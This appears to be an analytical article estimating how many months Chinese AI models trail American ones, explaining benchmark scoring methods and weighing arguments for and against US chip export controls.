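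Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can break into computers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes AISI's July estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was broadly unchanged in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

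The best overall estimate for K3 is a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index that the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Tester | Chinese model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | General | about 8 |
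| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 |
| AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking | about 4 |

The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026, although the rows are not strictly comparable. K3's performance was also uneven. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at hacking.

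### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. This allows comparison of models that took different tests, because solving half of a hard set of tasks indicates more ability than solving half of an easy one. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the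 time.

Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding the last day when the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. At the end of December 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index, at 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April with 146.8, so Qwen3-Max was eight and a half months behind.

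Small errors in the score can greatly change the estimated lag. If Qwen3-Max had scored 150, as GPT-5 did, its lag would have been only about six weeks, because no American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153.

The lag also depends on how evenly American models improve. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Epoch AI also estimates that the best American models gain about 14 points a year, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes about seven months. The two estimates of the lag differ because American models had recently made a large jump, so a Chinese model could match an American one only four months old and still score well below the newest.

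Scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, which is how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, in April 2026. Based on trends at Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 predicted that each lab would match it around the end of December, nearly nine months later. The forward-looking lag matters more for planning policy, but it is a forecast. By October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro already matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so Moonshot beat scaling01's forecast in at least one field.

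### Why one model gets several different lags

DeepSeek's own tests put V4-Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. But on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The mathematics problems are too easy to separate the two models, and they may have got into the training data because they are public, whereas CAISI has never published PortBench.

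The same problem affects the widely reported finding in Stanford University's annual AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in that index in March 2026. A lead that small can mean that the two models are equally good or that the test is too easy to show the difference.

Even independent rankings disagree. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's K3 third in the world, and scaling01 used the company's index to calculate a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index consists of agent work and short programming tasks, which K3 does well. Florian Brand complained on the Interconnects podcast that after every release each side picks its favourite benchmark, and one says the model is level with the best while the other says it is a year behind.

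A ranking can also change within weeks. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in October with a score of 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Publishing its weights would narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New American models had come out in November, although a revision of the index may account for some of the change.

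Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make the trained model look better than it is, because it helps most on tasks like those in the training questions. Epoch AI gives the example of a small Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. The small model scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97, but only 49 per cent on a harder science test where R1 scored 72.

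The Decoder reported a similar unevenness in K3, which was weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, and said this supported American claims that Moonshot had distilled Claude. Nathan Lambert disagrees, writing in Interconnects that distillation contributed relatively little to K3 at most. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro settles the matter, since Moonshot finished it after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is weaker evidence than he claims, because Moonshot had reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models.

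Public tests also leave out models that American companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. In that case, counting from the day a lab's own researchers get a model would add about three and a half months to the American lead. Chinese labs presumably also use their models before releasing them, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps a month longer.

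### Lambert's estimate and Liang's

After K3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, disputed estimate of six to nine. His main concern was how the world should handle powerful models that anyone can download, and he thinks it matters little for that question whether they are "3 or 6 or 9 months behind".

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more pessimistic. He told investors in May that his company was 12 to 18 months behind. His target was a gap of three to six months, which Lambert estimates Moonshot reached two months later. In 2024, Liang had cited a common view that China was one or two years behind.

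Liang's figure is also higher than CAISI's figure of eight months for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had just released. He may have been allowing for models that American labs had not yet released, or thinking of how long DeepSeek would need to catch up with the best of them. He was also raising money for chips, and a large gap that more chips could close is a good reason to invest. According to Yicai Global, he told the same investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources".

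### What else could explain the gap?

American companies would probably lead even without the controls. They spend roughly ten times as much on equipment as Chinese companies, and they began building large language models earlier. They also pay more for data and staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Part of the recent chip shortage in China comes from the Chinese government, which has also limited purchases of the H20 and H200 since 2025.

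The timing of the first rule makes it very hard to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing the gap between American and Chinese models before and after it. The rule took effect in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. American investment in language models then rose enormously, and Chinese companies rushed to build their own. Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, so it doesn't measure the gap before the controls. The first rule also let Chinese labs keep buying the A800 and later the H800, which were nearly as good for training as the restricted chips.

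Later rules had no clear effect on the lag either. It grew in the last months of 2025, after Washington stopped H20 sales, because no Chinese lab had yet passed o3. But it shrank in July 2026, although almost no licensed chips had arrived in the meantime. The lag seems to follow the release dates of a few important models more closely than changes in the rules.

The gap is much larger in training compute than in test scores. If Moonshot trained K3 on 35 trillion word pieces, it used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which came out three years and four months earlier. Yet K3 is only about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. xAI probably used more than 20 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for K3, but Grok 4, which came out a year before K3, scores about eight points lower.

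The lag in months is so much smaller because following is cheaper than leading. Epoch AI considers three ways in which labs with a tenth of the compute might keep up:

- **Inventing better methods.** Epoch AI doubts that this closes the gap, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest labs also employ excellent researchers.
- **Copying published or rumoured methods.** This helps, but American labs copy Chinese ones too.
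- **Distillation.** Epoch AI thinks it might let a lab reach a similar level with several times less compute, though not with ten times less.

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by the newsletter writer aiproem, reports another explanation from people around Chinese labs. They say DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the other labs close the remaining gap through post-training. One expensive pre-training run then serves the whole industry, which reduces the effect of a chip shortage.

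Economists can sometimes isolate the effect of a rule by comparing companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues did this in 2024 for American companies that had supplied Chinese customers newly placed under export controls. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in market value. This is good evidence of what the controls cost American business, but it doesn't measure how much they slowed Chinese AI. Measuring that the same way would require Chinese labs that were alike except in their exposure to a rule, and there are only about eight large ones.

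Test scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time a lab multiplies its compute by ten, which allows a rough estimate of the controls' effect. The estimate assumes that the compute gap causes the whole lag, and that a tenfold gap produces Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. Perfectly enforced controls would make the gap in new compute two to five times as wide as spending alone would. That would add between 7 × log₁₀(2) = 2.1 months and 7 × log₁₀(5) = 4.9 months to the lag.

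The effect so far is probably smaller, because enforcement has been far from perfect and data and experience also contribute to the lag. It could be larger if the shortage has kept Chinese companies from earning and investing more. These numbers measure only the gap between the best models. The controls have a more visible effect on how many customers a lab can serve.

### The case for the controls

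Two of the best-known supporters of the controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, have both worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. They argue that compute is the main limit on Chinese labs and that selling H200s to China would multiply the labs' supply of it.

Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, when Huawei will make the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s. Delivering the full order would have more than tripled that year's combined supply from Huawei and Nvidia, and delivering half would have doubled it.

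K3 is the best evidence against the supporters' view that compute is the main limit on Chinese labs. Its developer, Moonshot, is a start-up with little compute, yet it got within about five months of the leaders. Supporters can answer that Moonshot used Nvidia chips that it rented abroad, through a gap in the controls that Washington has since moved to close. K3 also required Moonshot's largest training run so far, which suggests that the company needed more compute to catch up.

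Supporters can also point to the months after K3. According to 佘, Chinese labs released only small, cheap models from late July until K3.1 Pro came out in October, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. But American companies also tightened their defences against distillation in that period, so a chip shortage is not the only possible explanation.

### The case against them

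Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that Chinese companies had responded by developing their own chips faster. Nvidia stands to earn billions of dollars if Washington loosens the controls, but Paul Triolo, who is affiliated with the Asia Society, has also argued since 2024 that they pushed Chinese companies to buy from one another and put Huawei at the centre of a domestic supply chain.

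On this view, a temporary shortage produces permanent changes. A lab that has adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia. Washington also loses influence, because it can't threaten to withhold a product that Chinese companies no longer need.

Supporters answer that extra demand doesn't help Huawei much, because it is short of factories and memory and already sells every good chip it can make. This is largely true for 2026, and probably until the late 2020s. It also means that Chinese buyers would mostly use H200s in addition to Ascends rather than in place of them.

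Critics can reply that Chinese companies have limited budgets, so money spent on H200s would partly come out of Huawei's sales. But the labs would still end up with more compute, because an H200, at $27,000, costs about two-thirds as much as the Ascend 950s needed to match its arithmetic performance. Selling H200s could therefore both hurt Huawei and help Chinese labs, so people who worry most about Huawei and people who worry most about DeepSeek can disagree about the same sale.

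### Would China have made its own chips anyway?

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the US put it on the Entity List. But Huawei already had reason to worry, because earlier in 2018 the US had cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, from American suppliers for several months.

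Chinese chipmakers also need customers. Before 2022 most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's products, and without the controls they might have kept buying them while Huawei struggled to find buyers. The controls brought Huawei customers, and Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips have done the same since 2025.

Critics of the controls can argue that they taught Beijing not to depend on American chips, while supporters can argue that Beijing was always going to protect Huawei once its chips were good enough to use. The history partly supports both arguments. China would have built AI chips in any case, but the controls probably led its top labs to start adapting their models to Chinese chips sooner. The separate controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have hindered this shift by limiting how many chips Huawei can make.

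### Does a few months' delay matter more over time?

Even if Chinese models stay the same number of months behind American ones, the difference in capability can still grow. Scaling01 measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. For software work, the time horizon doubles about every four months, so a model that is five months ahead can handle tasks 2^(5 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.4 times as long. That ratio stays the same as models improve, but the difference in hours grows. When the best American model can do a day's work, the Chinese one can do a little over three hours' worth. When the American model can do a month's work, the Chinese one can do less than two weeks' worth.

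The lag could also grow over time. Epoch AI points out that a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to help with its own research. In April 2026 it called the gains from this noticeable but modest, and expected them to grow within a few years. If AI research comes to depend mostly on how many of these copies a lab can run, the leaders will pull further ahead even if the ratio of compute stays the same. This is the supporters' strongest reason for accepting the drawbacks of the controls now.

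A five-month lag matters less for most other purposes. A bank answering customers' questions or an army sorting photographs can use a model that was the best in the world five months earlier. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are more efficient with their capital partly because they concentrate on catching up. If catching up stays cheap, the controls mainly determine how many people Chinese companies can serve, and at what price.

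Critics and supporters also differ on timing. Critics expect the benefits of the controls to fade as Huawei improves, perhaps from about 2030, while supporters expect the most important years to come before then. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most AI research has good reason to favour the controls even if Huawei ends up stronger. Someone who expects slow progress over decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market permanently.

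### What the November 2026 rule should show by mid-2027

A US rule gives data centres abroad until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for their large Chinese customers. Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies got more than a third of their compute by renting it abroad. If they lost nearly all of this rented compute, Huawei's entire chip output for 2026 would not quite replace it. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses most of the licence applications, the rule will be the best test so far of whether a lack of compute is what holds back Chinese AI.

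The two sides' arguments imply different results by the end of June:

| What to look at | If supporters are right | If critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on a broad index | 9 to 12 months | Still 4 to 7 months |
| Moonshot's next flagship | Not out, or no larger than K3 | Out, and clearly larger than K3 |
| Pre-training on Huawei chips | Only small models, or failed runs | At least one leading lab's main model |
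| Rented compute | Sharply lower | Moved to other countries or intermediaries |

Chinese labs' lag could reach at most about twelve months by the end of June. K3.1 Pro was roughly four months behind in October, at least at hacking, and the lag would grow by another eight months if no Chinese lab released anything better.

A Chinese lab could in principle pass the test on Huawei's chips. By Ryan Cunningham's method, 50,000 of the newest Ascend chips could repeat K3's pre-training in about 45 days, and Huawei should make several times that many in 2026. But a run ten times as large would take the same chips 15 months. The critics' case therefore depends on whether Chinese labs can keep up without training much larger models.

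The first few months will be weak evidence for either side. Chinese labs will have finished training many of their spring 2027 models before the deadline, and some may have rushed to do so. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation shortly before the rule, so either could explain a wider gap between American and Chinese models. A burst of progress in the United States would also widen the gap, even if Chinese labs had lost no chips.

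Comparing Chinese labs would avoid some of these problems. Moonshot trained K3 largely on chips abroad, while DeepSeek has reportedly kept its training in China. Both compete with the same American models and face the same defences. If the rule matters, Moonshot's lag behind those models should grow more than DeepSeek's between autumn 2026 and the end of 2027. But with only two companies and perhaps two large models each, one brilliant idea or failed training run could reverse the result. Adding Alibaba and ByteDance, which also trained abroad, would help, especially if the labs disclosed how much compute they used for each model and where they trained it.
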